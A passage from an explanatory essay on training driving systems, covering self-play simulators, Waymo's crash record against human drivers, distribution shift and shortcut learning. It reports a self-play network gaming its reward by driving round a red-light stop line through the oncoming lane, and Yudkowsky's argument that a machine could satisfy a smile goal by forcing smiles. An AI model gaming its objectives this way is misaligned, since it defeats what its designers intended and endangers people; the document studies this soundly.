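A similar penalty applied near the edge of the road. Training maximised a weighted combination of low penalties and high probability for the human drivers' actions. The network can learn from both in ordinary situations, but only from the penalty in situations the drivers never got into.

The table compares this method with three others. One copies the recorded actions directly. Another, "copying in a simulator", has the network drive during training and learn to end up in the same situations as people. The last uses only the penalties. A clip counts as a failure if the car hits something or leaves the road.

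| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of clips | Failures, all clips | Distance covered, compared with the human driver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying recorded actions | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Copying in a simulator | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Penalties only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Penalties and copying | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

On the hardest clips, the combined method had 38% fewer failures than the best copying method. Over all clips, it did slightly worse, though the difference is within the variation between training runs. It also covered less distance, so some of the extra safety may come from driving more slowly. Training with penalties alone produced abrupt, swerving driving, which suggests that the human examples supplied a lot that was missing from the penalties.

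Lu and colleagues also examined 40 failures of the combined method and 40 of copying in a simulator. Among these failures, the combined method clipped objects with the side of the car 8 times, against 16 for copying, and left the road twice, against 8. But it caused seven collisions by straying into another lane, which the penalties didn't cover, while copying caused none this way. In another 15 cases, a vehicle hit the car after it left its recorded path. Other vehicles in this simulator only replay their recorded movements, so they can't brake in response to the car.

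### Learning to drive without drivers

A more radical approach, self-play, uses no human driving. Copies of one network control all the road users in a simulation and learn from what happens to them. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues built such a simulator, Gigaflow, at Apple (*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, 2025). It places up to 150 simulated cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians on a map and gives each a destination. It rewards them for arriving and penalises them for colliding, leaving the road, running red lights and braking harshly, among other things.

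The weights on these rewards vary at random, so some agents drive cautiously and others run red lights. No agent can see another's weights or destination. A few occasionally brake for no reason or fail to see other vehicles, so the rest must learn to cope with bad drivers. Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took less than ten days on eight graphics processors.

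The researchers then tested the network on 44,097 eight-second scenes from Waymo's recordings, which they had not used in training. A simple formula controlled the other vehicles.

| Driver | Scenes with a collision | Scenes where the car left the road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded human drives | 0.61% | 0.32% |
| Network that copies human driving | 4.59% | 1.11% |
| Self-play network | 0.43% | 0.43% |

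Self-play clearly beats copying here, with less than a tenth of the collisions, but this doesn't show that it also beats people. The network collided in 0.61% of eight-second scenes, or about once every 22 minutes, which is far more often than real drivers crash. Most of these collisions must come from the test itself. When Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed the network's 187 collisions, they found that 42% of the scenes began with two objects already overlapping and that in 56% another vehicle made the collision unavoidable, leaving only five that the network could have avoided.

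They also report an average of 3 million kilometres between incidents in longer simulated drives. Every other road user in those drives was a copy of the same network, set to drive safely, so the figure isn't comparable with crash rates on public roads.

*DriveZero* (2026) found no consistent advantage for self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself, over training a single car among recorded and formula-driven traffic. The main benefit may come from practising and seeing the consequences, whoever controls the other cars.

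Self-play also leaves out most of perception. Gigaflow's network receives the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby objects, with some noise, instead of camera images. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained a similar system for the Estonian city of Tartu without telling it which objects were pedestrians. If that mattered, the system had to infer it from their size and speed. Such a planner doesn't depend on whether a labeller would call someone with a bicycle a pedestrian or a cyclist. But something still has to detect that person, and self-play that supplies the detections can't teach a camera network to make them. *TerraTransfer* (2026) addresses part of this problem by using a planner trained through self-play, without recorded human driving, as the teacher for an end-to-end driving system.

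### People still choose the goal

All of these methods arguably still depend on human judgement, because people decide that pain is what matters in a knee, build the simulator, and choose what to reward. The network in Tartu shows how much these choices matter. Its simulator penalised cars for crossing the stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction, so some cars learned to avoid the penalty by driving round the line through the oncoming lane. This accounted for about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues examined.

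The cars also had no reward for giving way. They stopped or slowed to let a waiting pedestrian cross in only 39% of test scenes. In 63 scenes with two cars approaching a junction, hiding the stop lines changed which car gave way only once, so the network had apparently learned to ignore the lines. The two cars still avoided crashing in all of those scenes.

That may be enough when every car runs the same network, but people expect others to follow the usual rules. *SPACeR* (2025) describes this divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues tested how much human driving data is needed to fix this in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026). They trained a small network to copy human drivers, then trained a second network by self-play with a simple reward (+1 for reaching the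 goal, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road) and a penalty for acting differently from the first network. In the test, the other road users replayed recorded human movements.

| Human driving used in training | Collisions the car caused | Left the road | Reached the goal safely |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
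| 52 days, without self-play | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Thirty minutes of human driving data cut the car's at-fault collisions by two-thirds. But it also left the road more than twice as often, so the share of fully successful drives hardly changed. The car seems to have learned from this data how to behave around people more than how to drive well in general.

The objection is therefore right that people remain involved, but their errors enter at different points.

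| Training signal | Human errors it can remove | Human errors it keeps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biopsy | Misreadings that most doctors share | Failure to suspect a lesion and take a sample; the pathologist's mistakes |
| Patient's report | Signs that the experts' grading system ignores | Consistent over- or understatement |
| Lidar and later frames | Mistakes caused by a blocked or distant view | Labelling conventions; objects missed in every frame |
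| Copying with penalties | Failure to recover from unusual situations | Drivers' habits that the penalties don't cover |
| Self-play | Drivers' lapses and bad habits | Gaps in the reward and the simulator |

People can also specify a goal without knowing the best way to achieve it. The people who wrote Gigaflow's rewards only had to recognise a collision, which is much easier than knowing the best way to merge three lanes of traffic into one. The network could then find ways of merging that nobody had shown it, just as a chess program can beat the people who programmed the rule for checkmate.

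The drawback is that a mistake in the goal, unlike labellers' random errors, doesn't average out. If a reward has a loophole, more training gives the network more chances to find it. But a reward has few enough parts that engineers can inspect them all, and one correction applies to every simulated drive. Sisask and colleagues suggest closing the red-light loophole with an extra penalty for driving through the junction on red. Giving way is harder to fix because they haven't found a general rule a program could use to tell whether a car has yielded at a stop line. They suggest that the network learn this from human driving instead.

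## Do driving systems outperform human drivers, and does perception explain it?

Crash records are a better guide to a system's safety on real roads than collisions in a simulator, which predict it poorly. US regulators have required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles since 2021. Waymo's driverless cars crash much less often than people do in the same cities. It is less clear how much of the difference comes from better perception, since people also crash because they are drunk, speeding or looking at a phone.

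### Fifty million miles without a driver

In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published its own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The paper covers about 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver between 2021 and 2024, and 222 billion miles that people drove in the same urban areas. Both counts leave out motorways. Waymo's cars had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower.

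The hard part was deciding which crashes to count. Companies had to report almost any contact, while people leave more than half of their crashes unreported. Raw counts would therefore make Waymo look far worse than it is. Teoh and colleagues dealt with this in four steps:

1. They merged duplicate reports, which reduced 1,692 records from all companies to 977 incidents.
2. They removed incidents that happened off public roads or while a human was driving, and those that weren't really crashes, such as running over small debris. After they also dropped two incidents with no usable description, 736 were left.
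3. They read the company's description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it, if the car had no expensive sensors and no famous name on its side. A crash that set off an airbag always counted.
4. They treated "maybe" as "yes", which counts against the companies.

This left 159 crashes, 64 of them involving driverless Waymo cars. The third step is subjective and relies on descriptions the companies wrote, but errors there are unlikely to explain the result. At the human rate, Waymo's driverless cars would have had about 203 reportable crashes. For Waymo to match the human rate, the researchers would have to have wrongly dismissed about 139 of the 308 driverless Waymo incidents they left out. The companies' reports also mention the police in 16% of the incidents the researchers dismissed, compared with 68% of those they firmly classed as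 reportable.

| Urban area | Waymo's driverless miles | Waymo's reportable crashes | Waymo's rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |
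| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

The Austin figure is almost uninformative because it is based on so few crashes. Waymo had two, and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. The Phoenix figure may make Waymo look slightly better than it is, since Arizona requires people to report damage above $300 rather than $1,000, which adds minor crashes to the human count. Waymo did a larger share of its driving in San Francisco than people did, but this hardly affects the overall difference, which is still 67% if we weight the human rates by where Waymo's cars drove.

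### Waymo's own figures

Waymo publishes a similar comparison, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The calculations are the company's own, but the crash reports behind them are public. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer in which any vehicle's airbag inflated. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, about 3 compared with an expected 58 for human drivers.

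Waymo's researchers have also published peer-reviewed studies using much the same method. After 7.1 million miles, they found 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer crashes with injuries. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that after 56.7 million miles, they found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries. IIHS used another way of selecting crashes and still found a large difference, so Waymo's result is less likely to depend on a convenient choice of method. But IIHS also relied on Waymo's mileage and crash reports, so the two results are not fully independent.

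### Why other companies have no crash rate

A crash rate is crashes divided by miles driven, but US companies have to report only the crashes. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the other companies don't, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

The comparison with human drivers depends heavily on how many miles the cars drove. Cruise, the General Motors company that stopped driverless operation in October 2023, had 41 reportable driverless crashes in the IIHS sample. If its driverless cars drove 5 million miles, their rate was 8.2 crashes per million miles, about twice the human rate. If they drove 20 million, it was about half the human rate.

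Tesla's robotaxi service began after the period that IIHS studied. But Tesla cars account for most US crash reports involving driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a person supervises. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this more to the size of Tesla's fleet than to a higher risk per mile. Even with mileage data, a crash rate per mile would reflect the system and its supervisor together.

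Rear-end crashes allow a comparison with human drivers that doesn't need mileage. In a rear-end crash between two cars, one strikes and the other is struck, so among human drivers the two roles are equally common. Jang (2026) applied this comparison in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* to every company that reports crashes of automated vehicles. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless vehicles struck another vehicle 0.12 times for every time one struck them. Without the largest operator the ratio was 0.14, but there were so few crashes that it could be anywhere from 0 to 0.45. Other companies' cars therefore also seem less likely than people to drive into the vehicle in front, but the ratio doesn't show how often they crash overall.

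### Which human drivers?

The human rate includes people who are drunk, drowsy or distracted. A critic could argue that a machine should easily beat these drivers and should instead be compared with a competent, attentive one. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate. Their own comparison reflects how people actually drive, which matters if a robotaxi replaces an average trip.

Waymo gives no crash rate for unimpaired drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Suppose people drive carefully for 90% of their miles. Careful driving would then be as safe as Waymo's only if the other 10% of miles accounted for 72% of all crashes, at about 23 times the careful rate. This seems unlikely, partly because careful drivers also get hit by careless ones.

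Insurance claims offer a somewhat tougher comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles in which one baseline was people driving recent cars with modern safety aids. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than these drivers. Compared with all drivers, it had 88% and 92% fewer, so newer cars explain little of the gap.

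The choice of area matters more. The table compares the human injury-crash rates per million miles that IIHS and Waymo use. Waymo's rates are higher partly because it assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. The middle column shows the IIHS rates with the same correction.

| City | IIHS | IIHS, corrected for unreported crashes | Waymo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
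| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

The correction accounts for the whole difference in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's estimate of the human crash rate is still more than three times as high as IIHS's. This is probably because IIHS used the entire urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo uses the city and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Dense districts have more crashes per mile. If Waymo's choice is right, IIHS understated Waymo's advantage in San Francisco.

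Other differences are harder to correct for. Almost half of Waymo's reportable crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of the human ones. Waymo's cities have no appreciable snow, and according to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars use only urban roads mapped in advance. People drive in the same cities, so these conditions don't undermine the comparison there, but they limit how far it applies elsewhere. Neither comparison adjusts for the time of day, and crash rates are higher late at night.

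Empty cars also make the injury figures look better. Nobody was in the Waymo car in 31 of the 64 crashes that IIHS counted, so fewer people could be hurt. Jang found that at least one person was injured in 66% of the more serious human crashes, 44% of those involving an occupied automated car and 14% of those involving an empty one. Empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity. They can't explain the 82% reduction in crashes with an inflated airbag, because the airbags in Waymo's cars inflate whether or not anyone is inside.

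Fatal crashes are too rare to show yet whether driving systems are safer than people. Waymo had none in the 50 million miles that IIHS studied, but at the human rate we would expect only 1.1. A system as dangerous as people would have had a one-in-three chance of having none. Over 271 million miles the expected number is about six, and a system no safer than people would still have three or fewer about 15% of the time. Waymo therefore doesn't publish a separate fatality rate.

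### A driver who never looks away

Since there is no crash rate for attentive drivers, Waymo simulates one. It calls this model NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict". The imaginary driver is always sober and always looking at the danger, which no real person is. It works as follows:

1. People study a dangerous situation and mark when the first sign of danger appears and when the danger has become clear.
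2. A formula turns the time between these moments into a response time. Waymo fitted it to recordings of real drivers who had their eyes on the road.
3. The model then brakes about as hard as people do in emergencies, with or without a swerve.

In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) compared Waymo's system with the NIEON model in simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They replaced either the driver whose unexpected action started the conflict or the driver who had to respond with Waymo's system, which gave 91 cases from 72 crashes. NIEON took over only when a case required emergency action, so it started from the speed and position that Waymo's system had chosen.

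| Outcome in the simulation | In place of the driver who started the conflict | In place of the driver who had to respond |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo avoided the crash without emergency action | 52 | 20 |
| Both Waymo and NIEON avoided it by emergency action | 0 | 10 |
| Only Waymo avoided it | 0 | 2 |
| Neither avoided it | 0 | 4 |
| Another vehicle hit Waymo from behind, whatever it did | 0 | 3 |

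Waymo's system avoided 79% of the crashes without emergency action, by obeying traffic rules, keeping its distance and slowing down early. In the 16 cases that required emergency action, it avoided 12 crashes and NIEON avoided 10. Waymo's system removed 93% of the risk of serious injury, compared with 84% for NIEON. All six of NIEON's crashes involved a vehicle turning left across its path, and in three of them it hadn't begun to brake or swerve before the impact. Scanlon and colleagues attribute Waymo's advantage in these six cases mainly to its earlier response.

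Avoiding two more crashes out of 16 is weak evidence, and the result comes from Waymo's own simulator. In a broader set of simulated conflicts, Waymo (2022) described its system as comparable to or better than NIEON. These results suggest that the system reacts at least as well as an attentive person, which is a much higher standard than the average driver. They don't show that it chooses a safer speed or distance than an attentive person would, because the simulations set both for NIEON.

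*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, June 2026) presents a newer model that covers more of what a driver does. The simulated driver keeps predicting what the other vehicle will do, and at first expects it to follow the rules. A measure of surprise builds up as events depart from what the driver expects and wants, and when it passes a threshold, the driver looks for a new plan. The simulated driver can therefore choose between braking and swerving, and can revise that choice.

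In one simulation, the car in front braked suddenly. The modelled driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive this, another 0.6 to accumulate enough surprise to react, and 0.2 to move a foot to the brake. At 15 metres a second, a car travels 21 metres in those 1.4 seconds. Less than half of the delay is perception, and that part involves noticing that the car ahead is growing larger in view, not recognising it as a car.

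Schumann and colleagues found that the model's braking times were close to those from earlier studies of people. The researchers also compared the model with people in a driving simulator who met an oncoming car that crossed into their lane. Most people steered round the car when it crossed at a steep or a shallow angle. At a medium angle, where it was hard to tell which way to go, most people crashed, and so did the model. The model also reproduced people's behaviour in a third kind of conflict, where a car turned into the driver's path, though the researchers had tuned it only on the first two kinds.

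The paper compares the model with people and doesn't test Waymo's cars. Waymo (2026) uses the model, which it calls ReD (for "reference driver"), to assess its cars, but its announcement gives no scores. The model is therefore good evidence of how attentive people respond, but it doesn't yet show that Waymo's cars do better.

### What produces the advantage?

A driving system could be safer than a human driver because it always pays attention, has sensors on every side, reacts sooner, drives more cautiously or recognises objects better. Comparing crash types helps separate these causes because each type depends on some of them more than others. The table gives the IIHS results. The third column shows how many crashes human drivers would have had over Waymo's 50 million miles, and the last shows the uncertainty from small numbers of crashes.

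| Type of crash | Waymo's crashes | Expected at the human rate | Difference in rate | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rear-ending another vehicle | 2 | 22 | −91% | −98% to −63% |
| Being rear-ended | 13 | 22 | −40% | −65% to +3% |
| Side or angled impact | 23 | 59 | −61% | −74% to −41% |
| Only one vehicle involved | 4 | 27 | −85% | −94% to −60% |
| Pedestrian involved | 1 | 4 | −76% | −97% to +69% |
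| Cyclist involved | 3 | 2.5 | +19% | −62% to +269% |

Waymo's clearest advantage over human drivers is in avoiding collisions with the vehicle ahead. A car directly in front is about the easiest object to recognise, so a driver who hits one was probably looking elsewhere, following too closely or slow to notice it braking. Constant attention and a safe distance could explain almost all of this difference. Lidar may also help, because it measures the shrinking gap directly, while a person has to judge it from how fast the other car seems to grow.

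Waymo's advantage over human drivers is smaller for being rear-ended, as we would expect, since that depends mostly on the driver behind. Still, Waymo's cars seem to be rear-ended less often than human drivers are, which suggests that they don't often cause these crashes by braking abruptly, a common worry about cautious robotaxis.

Waymo reports 2 single-vehicle crashes with injuries where people would have had 72. This category includes crashes into poles and trees, but not into pedestrians or cyclists. A human driver who hits a tree was more likely drunk, asleep or going too fast for the bend than unable to recognise the tree. Waymo's system can't be drunk or fall asleep, and the company designs it to keep to the speed limit.

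Perception's role is less clear at intersections. Waymo reports 15 injury crashes with other vehicles there and estimates that human drivers would have had 404. Jang found that the share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. In the Chandler simulations, Waymo's system never did what the original driver had done to start the conflict, such as run a red light or pull out into too small a gap. Obeying signals requires reading them correctly, but no unusual perception.

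Sensors on every side probably help at junctions too. A human driver turning left has to watch oncoming traffic, the crossing street and pedestrians, but can look in only one direction at a time. Waymo's system avoided the 20 Chandler crashes by slowing down early, but it also had to notice another vehicle's behaviour in time. The crash data don't show how much caution and perception each contributed. A comparison with robotaxis that rely on cameras alone, such as Tesla's, might help to isolate the effect of the sensors, but it would require Tesla's mileage.

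Driverless cars are also often stationary when a crash happens. Jang found that in sideswipes between vehicles going the same way, the automated vehicle had stopped in 65% of cases, compared with 6% for human drivers in the same position. In those cases the other vehicle hit the stopped car. The automated vehicles might be stopping out of caution, or they might be stopping in awkward places.

### Is the advantage smaller in the dark?

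People see poorly at night, while lidar works as well in the dark as in daylight. If better perception were the main cause of Waymo's lower crash rate, its advantage might be expected to grow at night. In the IIHS data, 41% of Waymo's reportable crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' reportable crashes.

These figures are shares of crashes, not crash rates, because nobody has published the mileage by time of day. If Waymo and human drivers did the same proportion of their driving in the dark, Waymo's crash rate would be about 52% lower in the dark and 74% lower in the light, so its advantage would be smaller at night. But robotaxis may well do more of their driving in the evening. If people drove 25% of their miles in the dark and Waymo's cars drove 38% of theirs, Waymo's advantage would be the same in the dark and the light. If Waymo's share were higher still,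 its advantage would be greater at night. Waymo's higher share of crashes in darkness is therefore not evidence for or against its perception.

Jang also cites Abdel-Aty and Ding, who matched 2,100 crashes of automated and driver-assisted vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human-driven vehicles. The vehicles with automation were less likely to crash in most situations, but 5.25 times as likely at dawn or dusk. Low light could be a weakness of some systems. However, the data mix driverless cars with cars that a person was supervising, so the figure can't be applied to Waymo. IIHS's results can't be used to check the figure, because IIHS counted dawn and dusk as daylight.

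### What a crash rate says about recognition

Crashes with pedestrians and cyclists come closest to a test of recognition, because people on foot or bicycles are smaller, more varied and easier to overlook than cars. The IIHS data included too few of these crashes to support a conclusion. In Waymo's larger dataset, its cars had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians where human drivers would have had 93, and 9 with cyclists where human drivers would have had 65. A system that often failed to detect pedestrians could hardly have had so few crashes, so Waymo's perception must at least be good enough for the streets where it drives.

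That is still a long way from showing that it recognises pedestrians better than people do. Drivers who hit pedestrians often didn't look at them, or saw them too late to stop. In an invented example, human drivers crash ten times in 1,000 dangerous situations, nine times because they weren't paying attention or were driving too fast and once because they misjudged what was in front of them. A machine that was always attentive and never drove too fast, but misjudged what was in front of it three times as often, would crash three times. That is 70% fewer crashes, about the reduction IIHS found. No published crash rate rules out something like this.

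Comparing Waymo's system with the NIEON model also doesn't show whether perception explains any advantage. People mark when the danger appears and when it becomes clear, so the model never has to recognise it. When Waymo's system responds sooner, it may have detected the other vehicle earlier, or it may have needed less time to decide and brake.

A car can also avoid a crash without classifying the scene correctly. If it mistakes a person pushing a bicycle for a cyclist and stops anyway, the mistake won't appear in the crash record. When a scene confuses Waymo's system, it can request more information from a remote employee, so humans may have made some of the hardest judgements in those 271 million miles. Because crash rates average over millions of ordinary miles, strange situations that the system handles badly may barely affect them.

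Waymo's cars have met Cunningham's weak standard on city streets, because they crash less often than the average driver there. His strong standard, which requires beating the best individual, is almost impossible to test. At Waymo's crash rate, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year for 50 years would have a 46% chance of never having a reportable crash, so even a lifetime without one wouldn't prove that a person drives better than Waymo's system.

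These comparisons are with human drivers, not with the labellers, who had far longer to study each scene. A system could have produced every crash figure above even if it recognised pedestrians slightly less well than its labellers.

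## Why do trained systems fail in situations unlike their training data?

A driving system can have an excellent record over millions of ordinary miles and still handle most strange situations badly. Test scores have the same weakness. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) points out that if engineers test a network on 10,000 held-out images, chance will rarely move its score more than one percentage point from its true accuracy. That true accuracy is the network's accuracy on an endless supply of images from the same source, in the same proportions.

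Suppose auto-rickshaws make up 0.1% of the vehicles in the training and test images, and the network labels all of them as vans. If it labels every other vehicle correctly, it scores 99.9% on the test, and nobody would notice the mistake. In a city where 30% of vehicles are auto-rickshaws, the same network is right 70% of the time.

The three main theories of why learning works all assume that new data come from the same distribution as the training data, according to *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024). There is no general mathematical guarantee that a trained system will perform well on inputs from a different distribution.

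### How a street can differ from the training data

Researchers distinguish several kinds of distribution shift. In the table, *x* is an image, *y* is its correct label, and P(*y* | *x*) is the probability of that label given the image.

| What changes | Usual name | In symbols | Road example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appearance | Covariate shift | P(*x*) changes, P(*y* given *x*) doesn't | Snow covers a cyclist's clothes and bicycle |
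| Frequencies | Label shift | P(*y*) changes, but each category looks the same as before | A network trained where cyclists are rare starts work in Amsterdam |
| Categories | Semantic shift | A *y* occurs that isn't on the menu | A sofa is lying in the lane |
| Relation between input and label | Concept shift | P(*y* given *x*) changes | The lane to the car's right carries oncoming traffic in Britain but not in France |

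A change in how common each class is causes the errors that are easiest to correct. Suppose cyclists make up 10% of the people in the training images, and a certain blurred outline is three times as common among cyclists as among pedestrians. The odds that such an outline is a cyclist are (0.1 / 0.9) × 3, or one to three, so the network gives "cyclist" a probability of 25%. In a city where half the people are cyclists, the correct odds are three to one, or 75%. The network still outputs 25%, but anyone who knows the new frequencies can correct this by multiplying its odds by nine.

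A network with no output for sofas must either label a sofa as something else or treat it as background.

### Many rules fit the same examples

Even perfect labels don't determine what a network will do with new kinds of images. For example, if an image has nine pixels, each black or white, there are 2⁹ = 512 possible images. A rule that sorts them into "yes" and "no" can put each image in either group, so there are 2⁵¹² possible rules. If people correctly label 100 of the images, 2⁴¹² rules still fit every label. For any unlabelled image, exactly half of these rules sort it into "yes".

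A network's design and training method favour some of these rules over others, a tendency researchers call inductive bias. For example, a convolutional network tends to treat a shape the same way wherever it appears in an image.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features separated the stars from the moons: shape, number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) and position. People would normally go by shape, but this network went by position. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing once the stars and moons could appear anywhere. A convolutional network could not have taken this particular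 shortcut.

A shortcut is a rule that works on test data like the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. Networks have learned to recognise cows partly by the grass around them, and then failed to recognise a cow on a beach. Another network described an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. A third appeared to detect pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients than others.

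### When the background predicts the label

A toy case shows why training can favour a shortcut even when a better rule is available. A network must tell cyclists from pedestrians, who are equally common, and each image contains two clues. The person's outline indicates the right category 90% of the time, because many images are blurred. The background indicates the right category 95% of the time, because cyclists are usually on the cycle path and pedestrians on the pavement. Assume that errors in the two clues are independent.

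The odds are 19 to 1 in favour of the category the background indicates, and 9 to 1 in favour of the category the outline indicates. When the two disagree, the odds are 19 to 9 in favour of the background's category, so the most accurate rule is to follow the background every time, and the outline never changes the answer.

| Where the network works | Background is right | Outline is right | Network is right |
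| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same city | 95% | 90% | 95% |
| A city where people ignore the markings | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Roadworks that swap the cycle path and the pavement | 10% | 90% | 10% |

Someone who judged only by the outline would be less accurate than this network on the test images but much more accurate during the roadworks. The training labels were all correct, and adding a million more from the same city would not help. Adding a few thousand from streets where the background does not predict the label would help, because there the network can lower its loss only by using the outline.

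Shortcuts still occur in recent general-purpose models. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gave seven models a line drawing of a cat with the word "DOG" written over it and asked them to name the animal they saw. Six answered "Dog" in all 50 trials. Text in a picture usually describes what the picture shows, so this shortcut often works. The instruction was slightly ambiguous, though, and a photograph of a cat might have led to fewer such answers.

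### The "Magical Categories" argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, generalised the point about many rules in 2008 while criticising a 2001 proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. Hibbard suggested that machines learn to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language, and that engineers then make human happiness, recognised in this way, the goal of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky had objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would recognise expressions better than people do, so it would not make a mistake obvious to us.

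The answer from Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories*, goes roughly as follows:

1. People label only cases that they have met or thought of. Nobody's collection of smiles and frowns includes a molecular smiley face.
2. An enormous number of rules agree with all the labels and disagree about other cases. A rule that counts molecular smiley faces as smiles fits the photographs as well as one that doesn't.
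3. The labels therefore can't settle which rule the machine learns. That depends on its inductive bias.
4. Which rule is correct depends on what people want the category for. In a new kind of case, this may involve considerations that played no part in the labelling.

So a machine can match people's judgements on everything that resembles its training examples and still misclassify other cases. He illustrates the fourth premise with life support. A machine could not learn from pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece whether switching off a patient's ventilator is murder, because nobody there had to consider the question.

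Yudkowsky retells a story, which he admits may not be true, about an army that trained a network to find camouflaged tanks. The network passed its test on held-out photographs but failed in use. The photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

The main reply is that deep networks have since learned many human categories much better than the argument implies. A current chatbot can explain that a molecular smiley face isn't a happy person, although its training text may well include Yudkowsky's essay. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on records of chess games, and the networks played better than many of the people in those records. Yudkowsky had ridiculed the idea of training a neural network to play chess using winning and losing games.

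The first three premises are true, but they don't show that mistakes will be common. If a network chose at random among the rules that fit its labels, it would classify only half of all new images correctly, even ordinary ones. Networks do far better than that, so their inductive biases must match the world, and people's categories, fairly well. Yudkowsky's argument is consistent with this, since he says that everything depends on inductive bias and doesn't call the problem unsolvable. Experiments are needed to determine how well these biases match for unusual inputs.

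The fourth premise is harder to answer. If human-shaped delivery robots used the pavement, there would be no correct way to classify them until people decided whether a car should treat them as pedestrians. The school bus converted into a camper van raises the same problem. A network trained on a lot of text about why people protect pedestrians might still guess what people would decide. But most strange scenes on a road do have a correct answer. A child in a dinosaur costume is a pedestrian under any sensible rule, so a network that misses the child has made a mistake.

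Yudkowsky adds that even a perfect smile recogniser would be a bad goal for a powerful machine, because the machine could satisfy it by forcing people's faces into smiles. A chatbot's correct answer about smiley faces doesn't address this worry, because it shows what the machine can recognise, not what it would pursue.

### What happened when researchers changed the test

In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 photographs for ImageNet, trying to change as little as possible from the original. They used the same source, similar upload dates and the original instructions to workers. Every network did worse on the new photographs, usually by 11 to 14 percentage points. The accuracy of the top network on the original photographs fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet's fell from 56.5% to 44.0%.

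One suspicion was that years of tuning had fitted the networks to the old test photographs. If so, the newest networks should have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning. But the order of the networks hardly changed, and the following formula predicted their new scores well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Since 1.11 is more than 1, better networks lost slightly less accuracy. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new photographs were a little harder. When they used only the easiest candidates, the scores returned almost exactly to their old level. The difference in difficulty, which they had tried hard to avoid, lowered the networks' accuracy by about as much as five years of progress had raised it.

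In the same year, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues made a much bigger change in *ObjectNet*. They had workers photograph household objects at home, with the background, rotation and camera angle chosen at random, so a chair might be lying on its side on a bed. Networks trained on ImageNet did 40–45% worse on these photographs. As *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) points out, part of the drop came from giving the networks whole cluttered scenes when their task was to name a single object.

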